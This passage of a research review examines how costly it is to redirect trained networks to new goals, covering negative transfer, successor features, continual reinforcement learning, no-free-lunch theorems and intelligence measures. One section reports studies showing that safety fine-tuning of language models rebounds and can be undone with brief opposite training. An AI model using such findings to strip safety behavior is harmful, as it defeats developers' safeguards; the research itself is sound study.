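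With 10 dimensions and a smoothness of 2.5, the first term is $\rho^{4/3} n^{-1/3}$. Features that cover all but a tenth of the target reduce it about 21-fold, and a network trained from scratch would need 10,000 times as many examples for the same reduction. The developer has to match the new network's capacity to $\rho$ to get this benefit, but $\rho$ is unknown in advance. With a fixed capacity, the theorem guarantees only the rate of a network trained from scratch.

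The guarantee concerns how fast the error falls for the hardest target in a class, so REFINE can still do worse by a constant factor on a particular dataset. In the stress tests, the researchers pretrained small image networks on CIFAR-10 images with some of the labels replaced by wrong ones, then adapted them to the same kind of images with correct labels. The last column shows ordinary transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

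| Method | 40% wrong labels | 80% wrong labels | From CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 56.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Retrained output layer | 65.5 | 19.5 | 38.9 |
| LoRA | 65.5 | 22.9 | 43.1 |
| DANN with the gate | 65.4 | 20.8 | 43.2 |
| REFINE | 66.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 |

With 40 percent wrong labels, every kind of transfer helped. With 80 percent, the other methods in the table lost more than 30 points, including the gate that had removed the harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments, while REFINE matched the network trained only on target data. REFINE beat that baseline on six of seven ordinary transfers, though sometimes by tiny margins. On the seventh, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it lost by about 2 points, so "prevent" in the title is slightly too strong.

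That last column also shows that the transfer method can do great harm even when the tasks are close. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are similar sets of photographs, and Achille and colleagues found moving from the first to the second easy when every layer could train. Retraining only the output layer, with the other layers frozen, lost nearly 18 points here.

### Sorting the causes

The same label, negative transfer, therefore covers losses with several causes:

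| Case | Baseline | Most likely cause | What reduced the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office photographs with a corrupted source | Same method without the source | Distance, mainly in the labels | Gating the source examples |
| COCO with strong augmentation | Random starting weights | Distance or lost plasticity | Self-training on the same pictures |
| OLMo-1B after 3 trillion tokens | Shorter pretraining | Growing sensitivity, perhaps lost plasticity | Less pretraining, sometimes a lower learning rate |
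| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, frozen features | Target data only | Fine-tuning method | REFINE, mostly |
| SmolLM2 with 360 million weights | The model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning method and choice of baseline | LoRA |

The most direct evidence that harm grows with the distance between source and target comes from the corrupted office photographs, where Wang and colleagues varied only that distance. The largest accuracy losses, in the REFINE tests, came from networks whose pretrained weights stayed frozen. When every layer could train on plenty of data, as on COCO, the loss was about one point in 44.

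If a change of method removes the harm, how the new method works determines what the original drop in performance shows about the model. LoRA took the 360-million-weight model from 11.5 to 14.8 percent while leaving its pretrained weights in place. The model must have had useful ability that full fine-tuning damaged, so the drop to 9.2 percent came from the training method. With 80 percent wrong labels, REFINE reached the same accuracy as a network that had never seen the source, which suggests that nearly all of its accuracy came from the new network. REFINE protects the developer from a bad result, but it doesn't make the pretrained network any easier to redirect.

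When a pretrained model does worse than a fresh start under one fine-tuning method, the result gives only a lower limit on how much the model could help with a better method. To show that the model doesn't help on a target task, one would have to try many fine-tuning methods and find that none beats a fresh start.

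## Controlled experiments: giving a trained system a new goal

Most of the target tasks so far required something the network couldn't yet do, such as spotting bruises or predicting how a protein folds. Claims about optimization power concern a different change, in which a system uses the skills it already has for a new goal. A robot that can already drive, grip and stack needs no new skill to fetch green apples instead of red ones. Teaching it to weld might take months, but that wouldn't tell us how easy it is to change what it fetches.

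Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called a reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as it can over time. An experimenter can change the reward while keeping the rest of the environment the same, which allows a fairly clean test of how hard it is to redirect the agent to a new goal.

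### A goal as a list of prices

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that stores its knowledge of the world separately from its goal. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum:

$$r = \phi^\top w$$

Here $\phi$ lists features of what happened in that step, and the weights $w$ give the worth of each feature. Only the weights change from task to task. One of their examples is a producer whose production lines are stable while the prices of its goods vary.

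Agents commonly learn the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect from taking it and then following a given policy. A reward $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma^t$ as much, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Since $w$ is constant within a task, it comes out of the sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_1 + \gamma\phi_2 + \gamma^2\phi_3 + \dots\big]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

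The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ predict how much of each feature the agent will meet if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They don't depend on the reward weights $w$, so when $w$ changes, the agent multiplies its stored successor features by the new $w$ and immediately has the value of every old policy under the new goal.

At every step, the agent picks the action with the highest value under any of its old policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that this combined policy does at least as well as the best old one, apart from errors in the estimated values.

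Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a crate of red apples three moves to its left and a crate of green apples five moves to its right. The two features record whether it has just picked up a red or a green crate. The robot has learned one policy for the weights (1, 0), which fetches the red crate and stops, and another for (0, 1), which fetches the green crate and stops. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the red crate is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ from the start and the green one $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

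| New weights (red, green) | Red policy | Green policy | Combined policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| (1, 2) | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| (1, 1.4) | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

With equal weights, the combined policy goes left for the red crate. Following the red policy would then earn no more reward, so the robot turns round and fetches the green crate, though neither old policy ever collected both. In the last row, the robot goes right first because the green crate on its own is worth more than the red one. Going left for the nearer red crate and then back for the green one would have been slightly better, but each old policy collects only one crate.

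Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss from using old policies on a new goal before any further learning. If the rewards of two tasks differ by at most $\delta$ in any step, a policy's total differs by at most $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. Moving the best policy for one task to the other can lose that much twice, because the old policy may earn less than it did and the best new policy may earn more. The gap $\delta$ is at most the largest feature length $\phi_{\max}$ times the distance between the weights. Allowing for an error of $\epsilon$ in the estimated values, this gives

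$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $w_j$ are the weights of the tasks already solved. The bound grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest one. It limits lost reward, whereas the exponential time law concerns training steps, so the two don't conflict.

The bound is very loose. For the last row of the table, it allows a loss of about 21.5, while the actual loss is 0.10 and the most that any policy could earn is 1.30. The distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of how much two goals differ, because multiplying every price by ten moves the weights a long way without changing the best behavior. But calculating the distance doesn't require running a transfer, so it avoids the circularity of Taskonomy's affinities.

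This kind of redirection takes little extra training when two conditions hold. The environment must stay the same, because successor features predict what will follow from each action, and a new ramp in the corridor would make those predictions wrong. The features must also be able to express the new reward. If the new job rewards stacking crates neatly and no feature records neatness, no choice of weights can represent that reward. The designer could add neatness as a feature, but the agent would then have to learn from experience how to achieve it. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, compare any two rewards in the same environment directly by the largest gap $\delta$ between them, which relaxes the second condition but not the first.

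Barreto and colleagues first tested the method on 250 navigation tasks in a building with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal region, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the rewards for the three classes of object changed at random. The method's average return was more than double that of an earlier policy-reuse method, which roughly doubled the return of ordinary learning. The method also worked when the agent had to learn the features from its first 20 tasks.

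In a second test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on reaching four of twelve positions. While it learned one of them, its performance improved on all twelve, including the eight it never trained on. The features there were the distances to all twelve positions, so the designers had already supplied everything needed to express the untrained goals. The test shows cheap redirection among goals that someone anticipated. (The retargetability theorems in the next section concern systems that can be pointed at many outcomes, whatever that costs.)

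### When the last task gets in the way

Ordinary agents store skill and goal together in one set of weights. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when such an agent moves from one task to the next, using two standard training algorithms, SAC and PPO, on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks.

In their first experiment, they trained the arm on three tasks in order, with 3 million steps on each: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object past a wall, and closing a window. An agent starting from random weights learns the pushing task easily, with a success rate of about 0.8 or higher. After training on the sweeping task, agents using either algorithm failed to learn the pushing task at all, although every weight was free to change.

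Ahn and colleagues give three reasons why lost plasticity doesn't fully explain the network's failure. First, only some of the usual signs appeared during the pushing task. Many units had stopped responding and the features had become less varied, but the weights were still changing a lot and the loss surface hadn't flattened. Second, four published remedies for lost plasticity left success on the pushing task far below that of a fresh agent. Third, the same network then did much better on the window task, which is hard to explain if it had simply become unable to learn.

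They then tested pairs of tasks, choosing 24 that an agent can learn from scratch within 3 million steps and sorting them into eight groups by the first word of their names. They ran 39 pairings of groups with ten random seeds and two algorithms, for a total of 780 runs. How much the first task harmed learning on the second depended on their order. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm when they came first but were harder to learn when they came second. Sweeping tasks caused harm when they came first and were also harder to learn when they came second, while plate-sliding tasks rarely showed either effect. The harm was generally greater with PPO than with SAC.

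For longer sequences of eight tasks, Ahn and colleagues compared an agent's success rate on each task, measured just after training on it, with that of an agent trained on the same task from scratch. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, and "Reset" refers to their remedy.

| Sequence | Fine-tuning, SAC | Fine-tuning, PPO | Reset, SAC | Reset, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −9.6 | −37.9 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
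| Random | −19.3 | −42.5 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| Hard | −50.0 | −62.4 | −4.1 | +2.5 |

Ahn and colleagues built the hard sequence from pairs of tasks that had already shown negative transfer and the easy one from pairs that hadn't. The gap between the two sequences therefore confirms that the harm carries over from pairs to longer sequences, but it isn't independent evidence that distance between tasks causes the harm. They didn't measure that distance, and they warn that tasks with similar names can be quite different. They also found negative transfer in a second set of simulated control tasks, and the final version of the paper, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds Atari games.

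The remedy uses two networks. The first is reset to random weights before every task and learns the task from scratch. The second never acts in the environment. It learns to copy the first while rehearsing a small sample of stored examples from earlier tasks so that it doesn't forget them. This removes nearly all the harm by giving up on transfer, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't draw on useful earlier knowledge. Each new goal therefore takes as much training as starting from scratch, plus the copying.

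In one variation, they reset the learning network but let it read the features of the network that stored earlier tasks. It still struggled with the pushing task after the sweeping task. The learning network's weights were new, so stiffness can't be the reason. The old features themselves probably misled the agent.

### Reuse, reset or practice on many tasks

Part of the harm may come from the training procedure, whatever the tasks. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tuned agents on every ordered pair in several sets of tasks. In one set trained with SAC, performance on some tasks suffered after training on almost any other task, and an agent could gain little even from retraining on the task it had just learned. Task distance can't explain that last result, because the task didn't change. The paper points to an earlier finding about SAC. At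 each switch, the agent discards its stored experience and gets a new output layer, so it starts out acting almost at random and learns from the experience it collects that way. Transfer between versions of the game Space Invaders was considerably better.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same contrast with a common measure. They averaged an agent's success over all of training, subtracted a fresh agent's average, and divided the difference by the fresh agent's room for improvement. If the fresh agent averages 0.6 and the fine-tuned one 0.5, for example, the score is $(0.5 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = -0.25$. Fine-tuning scored −0.265 on sequences of ten Meta-World tasks, 0.53 across variants of the Atari game Freeway, and 0.65 across variants of Space Invaders. The variants of each game share their controls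 and most of their rules, which fits the idea that redirection is easy when only part of the job changes.

Sun and colleagues define the distance between two tasks as the difference between their best policies, or between the values those policies assign to actions. This distance can't be used for forecasting because the best policy for a task isn't known until the task is solved. Their method therefore briefly tries three starting points on each new task (the last network, a second network that stores all earlier tasks, and random weights) and continues from the best. On Meta-World, where the trial lasts ten episodes, the method scored between −0.003 and 0.022, about the same as always resetting. On the Atari variants it scored 0.68 and 0.63. The short trial was enough to avoid negative transfer, but on Meta-World the method gained little from reusing earlier networks.

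Another approach is to train the agent on many goals in advance. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world in which an agent carries objects and combines them to make a requested item. The agent sees the map and the name of the item but not the recipe. The rules for combining objects never change, so a new recipe mostly requires familiar skills in a new order.

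Agents trained on only a few layouts or recipes succeeded much less often when moved to new ones. Those trained on a wide enough variety started on the new ones at close to their earlier success rate, even when the new recipes had a different structure.

Over ten sets of tasks in a row, the most varied training no longer gave the best results. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures in each set, success at the end of a set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it was 0.79 on the third set and only 0.81 on the tenth. Meanwhile, success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues think the network kept improving on what the sets share but stopped learning what was specific to each new one.

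The pattern held with larger networks, a transformer, and three methods designed for learning tasks in sequence, and it also appeared in a physics-based game. A set with 256 layouts and 256 structures has 65,536 combinations, compared with 256 in the smaller case, so it may take longer to master, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, an agent with more varied training can take up new goals quickly and still end up worse at them than an agent with less varied training.

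### Behavior that slips back

Developers give a pretrained language model a new goal when they fine-tune it to be helpful, polite or safe. The model usually has the necessary skills already, since pretraining text contains both polite and impolite writing. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, asked whether such a change is as easy to make as it is to undo.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved copies at three points during training. They collected each copy's answers, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward). The training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The difference ranged from under 1 percent to about 30 percent and averaged about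 10 percent. They call this effect resistance. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two directions use different text and some text is easier to predict.

The second finding, rebound, is that models trained on more examples of a behavior lose it faster when training reverses direction. In one experiment, models first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, learning to continue a text in a positive tone, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models with the most positive training scored highest at first, but their scores then fell fastest before the decline slowed and leveled off. Fine-tuning for safe answers gave the same pattern. Rebound grew stronger as model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and as pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

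Ji and colleagues explain both findings by treating the model as a compressor of all its training data. Under certain assumptions, a small amount of new data worsens the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and fine-tuning ten million, the fit to the fine-tuning data would change about 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The theory treats the datasets as if the model had compressed them together, so it leaves out the order of training. The experiments support the direction of the effect but don't test whether it is inversely proportional to dataset size.

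Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, followed the change step by step. Let $S$ be the chance that the model's answer shows the trained behavior. In the simplest version of their theory, for a single token, each training step changes $S$ in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{drive}}\Big]$$

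Here $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among answers that show the behavior, $b_i$ is its probability among answers that don't, and $p_i$ is its share of the new training data. The sums of squares are large when the model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the sums of $a_i^2$ and $b_i^2$ are both 0.5 and $S$ is 0.9, the rebound term is $-0.45 + 0.05 = -0.40$, which lowers $S$. At $S = 0.1$ it is $+0.40$. If the answers that show the behavior are more varied, so that the sum of $a_i^2$ is 0.1 while the other sum stays at 0.5, the term at $S = 0.9$ shrinks to $-0.04$.

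The pretrained state doesn't appear in this formula. The rebound term favors whichever kind of answer has become rare, and it cancels against the drive term when the new data match what the model already produces. The formula therefore doesn't require a return to the pretrained state, though the experiments show one. It does predict that the effect works in both directions, and this also happened in the experiments. Models fine-tuned to give safe answers quickly stopped doing so under opposite training, and models fine-tuned into broadly bad behavior lost it within a few steps of training on ordinary answers. Models trained on less varied examples also reached lower safety scores and lost them faster, so Huang and colleagues recommend varied data for safety training.

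In their most useful experiment for measuring how much training it takes to redirect a model, they trained models towards a behavior for different lengths of time, trained them away from it until their scores were back near the starting point, and then trained them towards it again. The models trained longest at first relearned fastest, although all the models' scores were closely matched when retraining began. This held for safe answers, for bad behavior, and for both positive and negative reviews. Two models that behave much alike can therefore need different amounts of training to reach the same goal, as the networks of Anguita and colleagues did after identical source tasks. No distance calculated from a model's current behavior could predict both amounts.

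These results cover models with 2 to 8 billion weights and short fine-tuning runs. The theory assumes that training on one example keeps affecting the others in roughly the same way throughout. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the two forces directly, and they don't know whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

### One kind of model, three goals

None of these experiments measured optimization power, but a small study by one independent researcher in spring 2024 did, using transformers with 18,000 to 402,000 weights. The researcher pretrained them to continue a number sequence, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to choose numbers that would steer the sequence's next value into a target set. Each run used one of three target sets.

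The measure was how much the model narrowed the spread of outcomes, compared with the spread when its choices were cut off from what came before. Unlike Yudkowsky's formula, this requires no ranking of outcomes. If all outcomes are equally likely without the model's influence, a share $p$ of them count as success, and the model succeeds with probability $s$, the narrowing in bits is at least

$$s\log_2\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

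Suppose six of eight values count as success and two models each succeed 85 percent of the time. The first spreads its results evenly within the successes and within the failures, so the narrowing is 0.04 bits. The second produces only one of the successful values and one of the failing values, so the narrowing is 2.4 bits. The second model steers its results much more than the task requires, perhaps towards something else.

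The study could tell the goals apart because a model's success on its own trained task predicted its measured narrowing well, while its success on the other two tasks didn't. This held even though a model sometimes scored higher on another task than a model of similar size trained for that task. Some models fell below the theoretical minimum, which the researcher attributed to measurement error and to outcomes not being equally likely.

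Larger models succeeded more often under all three goals. One would expect this if some of their ability were target-neutral, but all three goals were sets of values in the same sequence. The study also compared models only after training, so it measures their optimization power but not how much training it takes to redirect that power.

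## What redirection costs can show about target-neutral capacity

People who care about redirection costs hope to learn from them how far a figure for a model's optimization power can be trusted away from the goal it came from. The argument runs like this:

1. Redirecting a pretrained model costs steeply more as the target gets further from its pretraining.
2. On any fixed budget, then, the model can do well only on targets within a certain neighborhood.
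3. A model's capacity is what it can do on a given budget.
4. Its capacity is therefore capacity for that neighborhood.
5. A single figure for its optimization power leaves the neighborhood out, so it misleads anyone who applies it elsewhere.

Premise 1 is too strong. Part of the 250-fold gap between the apples and the motor in the packing shed's figures arose because the motor task was harder in itself. Only the remaining factor of 12.5, by which the model's head start shrank, is evidence that its ability is local. "Steeply" is also meaningful only if distance has its own unit and is measured independently of transfer results. And the cost should never rise far above that of training from scratch, since a developer can always do that instead.

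Step 2 works even if the number of examples required rises only gradually with distance, because any rise produces a neighborhood. A limit of 1,000 examples covers only the apples, 5,000 adds the X-rays, and 50,000 adds the motor. Steepness affects how hard the neighborhood is to widen. If the number required grows tenfold with each unit of distance, a limit ten times as high extends the neighborhood by one unit. If the number is proportional to distance, the same increase makes the neighborhood reach ten times as far.

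Premise 3 is a definition, close to the one Shah and colleagues use, and a reader can reject it. Counting only what a model does without further training gives a smaller neighborhood. Allowing unlimited further training expands the neighborhood to every target the network can learn at all, but a network with random starting weights could usually learn those targets too, so their inclusion reflects the network's design and the training method.

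Step 4 follows if we accept these steps. Step 5 is too strong, because a figure can be useful as long as we apply it only to the targets it covers. For instance, a standard set of image networks kept nearly the same ranking across familiar datasets. The argument then depends on which targets a figure covers.

### No free lunch

Target-neutral capacity cannot extend to all possible targets, according to a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. They apply to methods that search for a good solution by trying candidates one at a time, never repeating one, and learning only how good each candidate is. Averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, all such methods do equally well. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a method that heads for better scores with one that deliberately heads for worse ones. The second method's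 wins over the first balance its losses when each is weighted by its size.

Even the average search time is the same for every method. With $|X|$ candidates, $n$ of them good, it is

$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1}$$

tries, according to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. With 1,000 candidates and 10 good ones, that is 91.

Every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on inputs it hasn't seen, taken over all possible yes-or-no labelings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this happens because nearly all labelings have no pattern. Their bound implies that a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to store will almost certainly remove at most about 1 percent of the uncertainty in a million random labels.

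Every pretrained model is perfectly target-neutral over the set of all targets, but so is random guessing. Pretraining saves nothing on a typical target from that set, because a model can only get its labels right by memorizing them. Neutrality is therefore worth claiming only over a specified set of targets, and only if the redirection cost is low.

The set of possible targets matters even when it is small. Suppose exactly one of four crates holds rotten fruit, and each is equally likely to be the one. Finding it takes 2.5 tries on average, whatever order the crates are opened in. This set of four possibilities is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the crates always gives a possibility already in the set. Now suppose the fourth crate is never the rotten one. The set is no longer closed, and the search takes 2 tries on average if the fourth crate is opened last and 3 if it is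 opened first. Igel and Toussaint report that all methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely targets exactly when the set is closed under permutation, which is rare. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of yes-or-no functions on four crates are closed. Sets of practical problems usually aren't, one reason being that neighboring candidates tend to have similar scores.

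So one method can be better than another on the problems people actually have. But Wolpert insists that an uneven mix of problems doesn't by itself justify any particular method, because performance depends on how well the method matches the mix. A pretrained model's match comes largely from its pretraining data.

### Weighting targets by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took up the challenge of a single figure directly, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they score an agent $\pi$ by

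$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\mu$ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The weights are uneven, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply.

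Each environment supplies the reward and so defines the goal, which means that a score summed over environments is also summed over targets. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns reward in one environment and hardly any elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher. The score reflects the cost of redirection only indirectly, through the reward an agent misses while it learns which actions earn it. Because the agent starts afresh in each environment, the score can't show whether learning one goal makes the next one harder, as it did for the robot arms that learned to sweep before they learned to push.

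Weights based on program length depend on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at sorting apples and 0.1 at reading X-rays, and another earns the reverse. If the apple environment takes 10 bits to describe and the X-ray one takes 13, apple sorting counts eight times as much and the first agent scores much higher. On a machine that reverses these lengths, the second agent does. Changing the machine changes any program's length by at most a constant, which is a tight enough bound for many purposes, but a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

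*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that changing the reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. The proof constructs an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture while the agent follows a chosen policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. By choosing the machine this way, any computable policy can be made to score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent with the top score on its own machine, can be made to score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

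Those machines are contrived. *Universal Intelligence* conceded that rankings can change with the machine, but expected little change between simple machines when the agents are highly capable. However, nobody has found a principled way to pick the simple machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a machine be easy to simulate on some reference machine, but notes that the reference machine would then have to be chosen instead. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify their weights.

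Redirection costs can therefore be combined into a single figure, but the weighting has to be justified. The weighting favors simple targets, which needn't be close to what the model was pretrained on. The programming language Brainfuck, for example, has a very short description, yet language models solved few of the problems set in it.

### Scoring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rejects the search for a universal scale. Intelligence, on this account, is how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, given what it already knew and what it was shown:

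$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as success and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that lead to success, each with probability $P_C$. The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. $P$, the priors, is the fraction the system contains at the start. $E$, the experience, adds up the relevant and new information the system gets from training. $GD$, the generalization difficulty, is the fraction still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

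Suppose the shortest program for sorting apples takes 10,000 bits, or 4,000 bits if it can use the shed's pretrained network. The network's priors are then 0.6. If training supplies the other 0.4, the denominator of its score is 1, the same as for a fresh network that has to learn everything. The task is also less difficult for the pretrained network. If the difficulty is 0.1 for it and 0.3 for the fresh network, the pretrained network scores a third as much, although it needed far fewer examples.

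So the formula discounts the head start that Shah and colleagues treat as evidence of capability. Both approaches are reasonable for different purposes. A buyer wants to know what the network can do after a little training, and Chollet wants to know how good it is at learning. A low redirection cost can come from a head start or from efficient learning, and separating the two would require estimating how much of the solution the weights already contain. The short program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for school mathematics is a start, since its length is an upper limit on how much one model was missing.

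Chollet argues that people are specialists too. Given a small set of points on a map, people quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks have the same points and possible routes, and differ only in whether shorter or longer routes are better.

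Chollet also uses the example of physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a single fitness score makes sense, but no level of fitness would help a person on the surface of Venus. Results on human tests correlate partly because the tests contain only things that humans can do. Similarly, the ranking of image networks may be stable partly because they were all tested on the same few kinds of photograph.

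### A score that needs no target data

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, offer something that looks like a direct measurement of target-neutral capacity. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in pretraining. They rate it by the downstream free energy,

$$\bar F^1 = -\log \int_{B(w^*)} e^{-m K^1(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

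where $w^*$ is the checkpoint's weights, $B(w^*)$ the region of weights close by, $m$ the number of target examples, $K^1(w)$ the error on the target and $\varphi$ a prior over weights. The free energy is low when a large share of the nearby weights do well on the target, so that fine-tuning doesn't have to go far or be lucky. LogME averages over output layers in a similar way, but this integral covers the weights below the output layer.

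Computing it requires the target. Munn and Wei's proposal is to compute the same kind of quantity on the pretraining data, and they prove a link between the two:

$$K^1(w^{*1}) + \lambda^1\,\frac{\log m}{m} \;\le\; M K^0(w^*) + D + \lambda^0\,\frac{\log m}{m}$$

$K^0$ is the pretraining error and $w^{*1}$ is the best nearby set of weights for the target. $\lambda^0$ and $\lambda^1$ measure the model's complexity near the checkpoint on each task, and the proof assumes that $\lambda^1$ is no larger than $\lambda^0$. $D$ grows as the labels for the same inputs differ more between the two tasks. $M$ is the largest factor by which any example is more common in the target data than in the pretraining data.

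The bound depends on the target through $M$. If pretraining had only horses and the target has only cars, $M$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Munn and Wei also work out a case in which the inputs are normally distributed and only their distribution changes. With a standard deviation of 2 for the source and 1 for the target, and centers $d$ apart, their formula gives $M = 2e^{d^2/6}$. That is 2.4 at a distance of 1 and 807 at a distance of 6. At a distance of 6, a pretraining error of 0.001 guarantees only that the target error is at most 0.81, which is worse than guessing between two labels (0.69). The bound rises steeply with a distance that doesn't depend on transfer results, but the true error could stay small.

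$M$ can also change which checkpoint is best. If one checkpoint has a pretraining error 0.001 higher than another's and a complexity 10 lower, it is the better choice by Munn and Wei's formula for up to about 45,000 target examples when $M$ is 2.4, but for only up to about 48 when $M$ is 807. Someone who doesn't know the target can't know which to pick unless the checkpoints have the same pretraining error, which is the case in which Munn and Wei use the score without target data.

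The main experiment used ResNet-18 checkpoints pretrained on 64 CIFAR-100 classes with many different training settings and fine-tuned on 20 other classes. Across 85 checkpoints, the correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.82 on the full 20 classes and −0.89 on the average of 100 small tasks, each with five classes and five images per class. The best correlations from earlier measures were −0.77 and −0.44. But the target classes don't occur in the source, so on a strict reading $M$ is infinite and the theorem doesn't explain the result. The targets are also all small photographs from one collection, and averaging over 100 tasks hides any changes in the checkpoints' ranking from task to task. The result is good evidence that some checkpoints are easier to adapt to a range of similar tasks. To test neutrality, one would rank the same checkpoints again on X-rays and spectrograms.

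### Are the important targets nearby?

Defenders of a general notion of capacity can reasonably reply that most possible targets don't matter to anyone, and that a model pretrained on a large part of the internet may be close to nearly all the ones that do. Goldblum and colleagues give a reason to expect this, arguing that real problems share simple structure, so one learner biased toward simple answers can serve many fields. They turned tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and found that networks designed for photographs fitted the true labels better than random labels. GPT-3 assigns higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and so do language models with random weights.

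This argument is fairly convincing for general learners but weaker for pretrained weights, because an experiment on what a network can learn from airline data doesn't measure how many examples pretraining on something else would save. Anyone who makes this reply also accepts step 4, since "the targets people care about" are a neighborhood, if a large one. The broad image network of Mensink and colleagues did well on new targets mainly when its training data already covered the target's domain. If a system ends up with a goal nobody intended, that goal may lie outside the neighborhood.

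### Is the measured cost too high?

Fine-tuning and prompting can both redirect a model. If a paragraph of instructions is enough, the true redirection cost is at most that paragraph, however many examples fine-tuning would have taken. Any measured redirection cost is therefore an upper bound on the lowest possible one. This weakens premise 1, which requires the true cost to be high for tasks far from pretraining.

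But needing fewer examples doesn't necessarily make the curve flatter. If good prompting cut the number of examples needed for the apples from 200 to 5 but left the motor's at 50,000, the ratio between them would grow from 250 to 10,000. There is little evidence on whether near or distant targets gain more. Worked examples in the prompt barely helped with the odd programming languages, which suggests that prompting helps distant targets least, though a coding agent with the right tools can sometimes work around an unfamiliar language. Lower bounds that hold for every method could settle the question, but the minimax bounds cover only simple models.

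### Is affordable redirection enough?

An argument that a system is dangerous may not need to assume that its capacity is target-neutral. It may be enough that somebody has the resources to redirect the system to one harmful target, even if that takes 250 times as much as redirecting it to a harmless one. Nothing in the five steps counts against this version of the argument.

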